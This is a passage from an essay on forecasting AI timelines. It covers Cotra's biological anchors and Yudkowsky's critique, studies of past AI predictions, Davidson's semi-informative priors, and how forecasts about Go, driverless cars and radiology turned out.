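Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that manages a research project. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the brain power of a tiny worm.

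Each anchor is a spread of possible values around the figure in the table. Cotra weighted and combined these spreads to get the probability that a given amount of computation is enough. She then estimated how much computation a project could afford each year. She assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years.

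Suppose a project can afford the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which becomes possible around 2050 in Cotra's model. That amount is well above the typical values for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, so most of their combined 30% counts toward the probability of success. It equals the middle value for the medium-horizon anchor, which adds half of its 30%. The long-horizon and evolution anchors add little, so the total is roughly 45%. Cotra's full calculation gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

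In 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help build the rest. She also considered the short-horizon anchor, which required less computing power, more likely because programming gives quick feedback. AI had also improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

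### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thought that improving the anchors could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others to argue that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. He says that only the first can be graphed reliably, and that not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

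Yudkowsky compares computation to electrical power. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept a comparison based on computation only because they know less about it. He also denies that such estimates are as likely to be too early as too late. Because knowledge accumulates, he argues, builders in 2040 will have methods that need less computation than any that could be described in 2020, so an estimate based on known methods will be too late.

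Cotra's model did include better algorithms, by assuming that they steadily halve the computing power needed for a given result. Yudkowsky replied that this assumption gives absurd results for the past. It implies that with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power, people could have matched anything neural networks did in 2021. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so extra power alone would probably not have been enough.

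One reply is that the model can still provide an upper limit on the arrival date. Epoch AI's guide describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when this becomes affordable could serve as a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky's argument about growing knowledge is compatible with this, but people who quoted 2050 usually treated it as a central estimate.

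Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also replied in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), calling the approach the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others that people have tried. He said that comparisons between natural and human-made devices had roughly worked in a few cases where the answer was known, but admitted that the evidence for this was limited and fragile. He also conceded that the report's timelines were too long, mainly because it ignored how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative.

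Yudkowsky's early forecasts were no better than the ones he attacks. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human intelligence, which he now cites against himself. By 2021 he offered few dates, although Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had, not entirely seriously, given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

### Which inputs held up

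Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with later measurements. Cotra came close on hardware prices and on companies' willingness to spend. This was impressive in 2020 because she anticipated much of the data center boom that followed. She made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

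She forecast that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, meaning that a given result took a third as much computation each year as the year before. After five years, training would be about four times as efficient at the first rate and about 240 times as efficient at the second. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the gains come from better data as well as better algorithms.

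Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much training six networks from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The amount had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two or three years instead, because she thought progress would be harder on a broad ability than on a single benchmark. But efficiency improved faster on the hardest tasks, where more improvements remained to be found. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

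A simplified version of her model shows how much the error mattered. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 300 billion times as much.

| Assumption about progress | Growth in effective computation per year | Year that the anchor is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 times | 2049 |
| The same, with algorithms improving as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured | 3.1 times | 2043 |
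| Rates measured by 2025 | 10.7 times | 2031 |

This arithmetic ignores the other anchors and the limits on spending, but it comes close to the published results. Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. Davidson had added the effect that Shah mentioned, AI speeding up AI research, but on its own this had moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. The mistaken rate for algorithms therefore seems to explain more of the difference than Shah's account suggests.

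Astral Codex Ten takes this as encouraging for forecasting, since correcting one or two numbers makes a 2020 model agree with the opinions of 2026. But that agreement doesn't show that the model was right. Transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2026, so nobody knows whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right requirement, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could know. He was right that advances in knowledge would make the estimate err on the late side, although the gains came from improving large neural networks rather than from the radically different methods he expected.

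The report may also have been overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organization Apollo Research, noted in 2022 that Cotra had entered single values rather than ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have raised the probability of early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

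Newer models still use the trend in computation but no longer estimate the amount required from the brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model estimated the computation required from measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete. Using measurements of AI itself answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but the forecasters still have to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach that milestone.

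## Studies of past predictions and what they were taken to prove, 2012 to 2021

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra tried to calculate when human-level AI would arrive. Other researchers studied collections of past predictions to find out whether the forecasters had shown any skill. The best-known of these studies reported that experts did no better than anyone else, but that result came from a misread spreadsheet. Most of its other findings held up, though they support a weaker conclusion than many people have drawn.

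### Ninety-five dates

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used these 95 to test several common beliefs about AI forecasts.

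The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if a forecaster gave one, and the median answer for a survey. Some people had predicted only partial AI, or AI far beyond human level. He did not adjust their dates, because the list had about as many predictions of one kind as of the other.

This method sometimes assigns different dates to people who probably agree. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". Armstrong's rules could put their dates 50 years apart, because "within" can be read as a range that starts now.

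The forecast dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that even without those seven, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 26 years. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so many of these forecasts must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts accepts this but adds that the forecasts may still be informative when combined.

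Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They found that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and called this cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that range. The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career.

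Another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", did worse. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine had proposed that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

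Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI forecasts to be poor. Research on expert judgment shows that experts do well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI have neither advantage. They also distinguished goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and money, from goals that need new insights, which are much harder to predict. One of their examples of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought the long time it had gone unproved hinted that a proof was not close. They considered AI harder still to forecast because nobody knows which insights it needs, while the Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated.

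### The misread column

In their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to forecasts of when AI would arrive. They reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) had chosen dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and that graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

Katja Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data did not record who was an expert. The data did record how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of the eight possible answers was "expert authority". This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistaken this group for a list of experts.

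The mistake mixed experts with non-experts. An expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who repeated experts' views counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation in Life, was among the "experts", while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using four groups that Grace's organization, AI Impacts, had defined by what people worked on. One group was researchers who specifically studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with a human range of mental abilities.

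| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although they are small, with fewer than ten people among the "others". Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that either group was more skilled at forecasting, because human-level AI has not yet arrived.

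The correction removed the evidence that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts. It did not affect the finding that forecasters disagree widely or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. The preference for dates in the next few decades also remained, but mostly among AGI researchers and futurists. Armstrong thought AI researchers showed it too, though only about a quarter of them chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

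### Who got into the record

AI Impacts also cleaned the collection by removing survey results, duplicates, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It added a few predictions that the original search had missed, for a total of 65. The median predicted date, by Armstrong's method, stayed at 2030.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made these 65 predictions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who had debated such questions since the 1990s, many of them on the same two mailing lists. Interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 produced 23 more. These three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%.

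The people who built the collection were close to some of the people in it. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists, and MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people searching from within another community, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. He came across several forecasts in his own reading that the collection lacked.

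Such a collection can mislead in at least two ways. Eighteen people who have read one another's arguments for years provide less evidence than eighteen strangers, because they may share a mistake. If several of them accept the same estimate of the brain's computing power, for example, their predicted dates will cluster even if that estimate is wrong. The predictions are also spread unevenly over time, with more than a third coming from a single interview series, so the collection provides little evidence of how opinion changed over sixty years.

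Early dates may also get into print more easily than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people who expect AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a century, and that publishers prefer alarming or surprising claims. A book's subject can have the same effect. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and collectors of predictions will record their dates, but those who expect it later may not mention it.

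Collectors can make this worse. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a conversation test by 2029, and the collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. In another case, somebody had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection recorded the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and left out the rest. If the group had been asked about 30 years instead, some of the same people would have been recorded as forecasting 30 years.

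These problems affect surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements by similar people. For example, the median date was 2040 in a survey of AGI researchers and 2033 in AGI researchers' public statements, although it was 2031 among the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed. Overall, AI Impacts estimated that publication made the median date less than a decade too early. That is too small to explain the founders' errors, which were often several decades.

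The effect may have been larger in the early years. All six predictions in the collection from before 1980 gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. By contrast, AI Impacts puts the median in the 1972 survey at 50 years, although respondents could not choose anything between 20 and 50. The founders who published dates were probably more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

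Optimism may also draw people into the field. AI Impacts (2015) judged that this selection effect makes AI researchers, and especially AGI researchers, underestimate the time to human-level AI by decades. But the evidence shows only that enthusiasts give earlier dates than other people. Only the actual date would show which group is biased, and a median of 2033 looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2015.

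### Always twenty years away

The joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away is partly true. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that people who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long as people who made them later. But the typical predicted wait was nearer 30 years than 20, and almost two-thirds of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years.

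A forecaster can reasonably say in 1970 that AI is 20 years away and say the same in 1990, even though the first forecast was wrong. Suppose the forecaster thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it does not arrive in the next 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so the forecaster's median is 20 years away. If a year passes without AI and the forecaster still believes the 3.4% figure, the median will still be 20 years away.

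Years of failure should usually lower that 3.4% and technical progress should raise it, so the two might roughly cancel. AI Impacts makes a similar point but still counts the constant wait as some evidence against forecasters. So much changed between the 1960s and the 2010s that people paying attention would probably have changed their estimates more.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions in the collection had failed. The waits they predicted were similar to those in the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts showed that this doesn't follow, because predictions of short waits fail first.

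Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people predicted AI: one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, the failed predictions are these:

| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Not yet due |
| 2000 | Failed | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Half of the six failures looked only 10 years ahead, although each group had divided its predictions evenly. If a new group made predictions in 2010, it would have to be much more optimistic than the old ones to give the whole collection the same mix as the failures. For example, six of its members could predict 10 years, three 20 years, and none 30. A match between failed predictions and all predictions is therefore a sign that forecasters' habits have changed. The real data include only 15 failures,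 so the match there is weak evidence for any conclusion.

### The argument from past failure

Many people conclude that today's forecasts of human-level AI are too early because past ones were. Muehlhauser undertook his study partly because he kept encountering this view. The argument depends on the assumptions that past forecasters erred consistently, that current forecasters share their faults, and that nothing about today's AI makes an early date more likely than it used to be.

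The evidence that AI forecasters have consistently been wrong is weaker than it seems. Muehlhauser found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The early failed forecasts therefore came largely from one generation and a small number of people. Counting these failures is also a poor test of forecasters, because human-level AI has not arrived. Every forecast of it that has come due was therefore too early, and none can yet have been too late, which would be true even if most forecasters were excellent.

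Whether current forecasters share the founders' faults depends partly on their methods. The founders generalized from programs that solved small, tidy problems. Cotra used measured trends in computing, and Astral Codex Ten now judges the date she predicted to be about twenty years too late. That is only one forecast, and the judgment depends on other forecasts, but it shows that newer methods don't necessarily predict AI too early, as the founders did. Old and new methods still share a weakness, because forecasters get no feedback on their dates for human-level AI until it arrives.

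A skeptical forum post, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, cites missed predictions from 2016 and 2025 as a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. These misses are more relevant than Simon's because they concern modern neural networks. But misses alone can't show how often forecasters are wrong, or whether they tend to predict too early or too late. That also requires counting the forecasts that came true and the achievements that arrived sooner than expected.

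The assumption that nothing important has changed is the hardest to defend. General-purpose models in 2026 do a great deal that no machine could do in 1970. That progress doesn't show how much work remains, and the founders also believed their programs showed that general intelligence was near. But someone who predicts "twenty years" today has far more evidence than someone who did so in 1970.

Even if many past forecasts gave dates that were too early, the next one might not. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2040, and that once a decade from 1960 onward somebody predicts it is 20 years away. The six forecasts from 1960 to 2010 are too early, the one from 2020 is exactly right, and the one from 2030 is too late. A person who always expected the latest forecast to be too early would have been right about the first six and wrong about the next two.

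Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that some people also predicted airplanes and nuclear weapons decades too early, while others said two years before each succeeded that it was still 50 years away. Past failures are therefore a better reason to give a wide range of dates for AI than to give a late date. Armstrong and Sotala reached a similar conclusion in 2012, calling for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any date for AI.

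### Turning failure into a probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a way to calculate how much the decades without success in building AGI should affect forecasts of it. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

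He began with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* sunrises, the probability of another is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

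For AI, each year is a trial, and another year without AGI takes the place of another sunrise. After *n* years of failure, the probability of *m* more is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × ... × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The probability of success within *m* years is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

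The 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2026 all count as failures, which gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of success in the next ten years. Davidson did the calculation from 2020, after 64 years of failure, and got 16/81, or about 20%, for the next 16 years.

The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. Davidson considered several dates, and the last column of the table updates the calculation to 2026.

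| Start of counting | Why one might start there | Chance by 2036, as of 2020 | Chance by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial Revolution | 7% | 4% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 17% | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 20% | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 43% | 27% |

The choice of starting date depends on what held AI back, which the rule can't determine. Someone who agrees with McCarthy that ideas were the main obstacle has reason to start in 1956, but someone who agrees with Moravec that early computers were hopelessly weak might ignore everything before 2000, since failures on inadequate machines are weak evidence about the chances of success on better ones.

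The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Replacing years with months barely changes the current answer, since 840 months of failure give a 12.5% chance of success in the next 120. But if each trial is a year of work by one researcher, growth in the field matters a great deal. If researchers do as much work on AI in the next ten years as they did in the previous seventy, the total number of trials doubles, and the rule gives a probability of about 50%. In Davidson's 2020 calculation, counting researcher-years gave a probability of 71% by 2036.

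### Davidson's correction

Laplace's rule has a more serious flaw. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have been more confident than Simon. Davidson argued that because the rule's initial probabilities are so high, its later estimates are also too high, even after decades of failure.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the simplest version of his formula gives a probability of

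*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

for success in the next *m* years. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, as of 2020 | Chance by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson chose 1 in 300 as his central value by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. He listed 11 major advances that scientific fields had set out to make, which took a median of 75 years to complete. This favors a fairly high starting chance, but the list leaves out fields that failed. He also considered how rarely a technology has transformed work and society, which favors a lower chance. Finally, he compared AGI with well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is solved per year of research.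 He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

If the starting chance of AGI is low, years of failure reduce it only slightly. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without AGI cut the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. If the chance started at 1 in 300, the same 64 years cut it only to 1 in 364, because a person who expected a long wait learns little from waiting 64 years. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 could not be relying mainly on the field's failures, and must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

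He then accounted for growth in the field. When he counted percentage increases in total research instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, it rose to about 15%. After combining these approaches and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

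The model treats AGI as a single event that was most likely to happen in the first year, which is unrealistic. Davidson also tried versions in which AGI required several separate achievements, which made early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the probability by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The choice of starting chance affected the result more than the number of achievements did.

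A much larger limitation is that the model ignores how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson left this out deliberately and acknowledged that some people would consider it the most important evidence. He offered his 8% as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, so it isn't his full forecast. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the model's probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% when calculated in 2020 to under 3% when calculated in 2026, because six more years have passed without AGI. Over the same period, Cotra and many other forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because they had seen what the new systems could do.

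## Forecasts about Go, driverless cars and radiology, 2012 to 2026

Nobody can yet check Cotra's forecast of 2050 or Davidson's of 8%, because both concern future dates and machines that don't exist. Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. In 2014 a leading Go programmer expected a computer to take about ten years to beat a top professional, but a computer did so in two years. In the same decade, car companies promised driverless cars years before they could deliver them. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, expected AI to overtake radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026.

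### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, the best Go programs could not challenge a decent amateur, according to *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win* (2014), a Wired article reprinted by Weiqi to Go. By March 2014, the program Crazy Stone could beat a professional if it started with four extra stones. The reporter asked its programmer, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without that help. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

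In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. CNRS News reported that AI researchers had not expected this for about another ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would win by at least that margin.

Coulom's date was about eight years too late. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also said ten years, but in 2007, so his date was almost exactly right. However, he wrongly expected brute-force search to win at Go as it had at chess.

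IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains why the method that won at chess did not work for Go. Go allows about 250 moves in a typical position, against 35 in chess. Even if a program skips every position it can, looking twelve turns ahead means examining

2 × 250⁶ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴ positions.

At Deep Blue's speed, that would take 28 days, compared with 18 seconds for chess. Go positions are also harder to score than chess positions, because all stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern around them.

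From 2006, Coulom and others partly avoided the scoring problem. Their programs judged a move by playing out many fast, partly random games after it and counting the wins. They played more games for the moves that did well. Go programs improved quickly for a few years and then more slowly, so a forecast of ten more years was a reasonable extrapolation in 2014.

AlphaGo kept this kind of search but guided it with two deep neural networks. DeepMind trained the first on 30 million moves from games by human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44% (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. The second network learned to estimate from a position who would win. The first network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the second reduced the need to play games out. AlphaGo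 therefore examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. According to Scientific American, it had already won 494 of 495 games against the best earlier programs.

Coulom had not anticipated these networks, and in March 2014 he had little reason to. That December, two research groups reported that neural networks could predict experts' moves much better than older methods, so forecasters in 2015 had a warning that Coulom lacked. He also wrote Crazy Stone largely alone, while Google could pay for a team of about twenty and a lot of hardware. Because he gave no probabilities, nobody can tell whether he was overconfident.

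### What the car companies promised

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009 and turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The table lists some of the best-known promises by Google, Waymo, Tesla and Ford.

| Who and when | Promise | Date implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people can use the cars | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
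| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 | Tesla still had staff in its taxis in 2025 |
| Ford, 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its driverless car venture, in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | Early 2020s | Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 |
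| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla carried its first taxi passengers in 2025 |

All five forecasts were too early, by very different amounts. Brin missed by about three years, if we are generous and count one suburban area. Musk, who has also given dates for general AI, said "next year for sure" about a fleet that Tesla was still far from having six years after his deadline.

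The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that eighteen had come due and none had come true. Brooks chose the predictions himself and applies a strict standard, so the chart can't show how often car executives are wrong in general. He also points out that "self-driving" once meant a family car that could go anywhere without a human driver, but now usually means a taxi in a limited area, with remote staff who can help it.

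### Driverless services in late 2026

Even by the newer meaning, driverless services exist but are small. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, roughly 6% of the million daily rides it had planned for in 2018. It was then in six metropolitan areas and said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. With two months left, it was less than halfway there. According to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the same number it announced in 2018.

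*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes more detailed figures from California's regulator. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles there, 48% of them without a passenger. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Brooks had written in January that people believed such help came every few miles. Help was much less frequent by the regulator's count, although that count may leave out advice to cars that kept moving.

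Tesla is far behind Waymo. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling a fleet of about 30. In July 2026 Tesla reported that its taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

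### Why the schedules slipped

A car that handles ordinary traffic can look nearly finished, because the remaining problems are individually rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and each comes up once in a million miles. A car then meets one every 1,000 miles on average, so a 50-mile demonstration will probably go smoothly even if the software can't handle any of them. If engineers solve 900, a car will meet an unsolved one every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives as much as Waymo's did in California last summer would still have more than 3,000 such encounters in three months.

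One such situation arose on December 20, 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks describes a smaller example outside his own house, where a Waymo repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. He stood in its way until it stopped trying. A human driver would have understood the scene and turned around.

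Companies also have to show that the cars are safe, which takes a lot of driving. If crashes of some kind happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did this calculation in 2016, when American drivers were causing about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

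Serious injuries are more common, so a comparison with human drivers needs fewer miles. Waymo puts the human rate in its areas at 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough. Its cars had about three, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence, although Waymo did the comparison itself. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

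Regulators slowed some services. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors closed the service in December 2024. California approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. But regulation explains less of the delay than rare situations do. Arizona and Texas demanded little from the companies for years, and driverless services arrived late there too. The Cruise case also shows that a company may lose its permits because its cars, or its reports about them, aren't good enough.

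### A skeptic's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He most recently scored them in mid-2026.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
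| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo was in five in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet due, probably right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Arguably eight years too late |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Almost certainly right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
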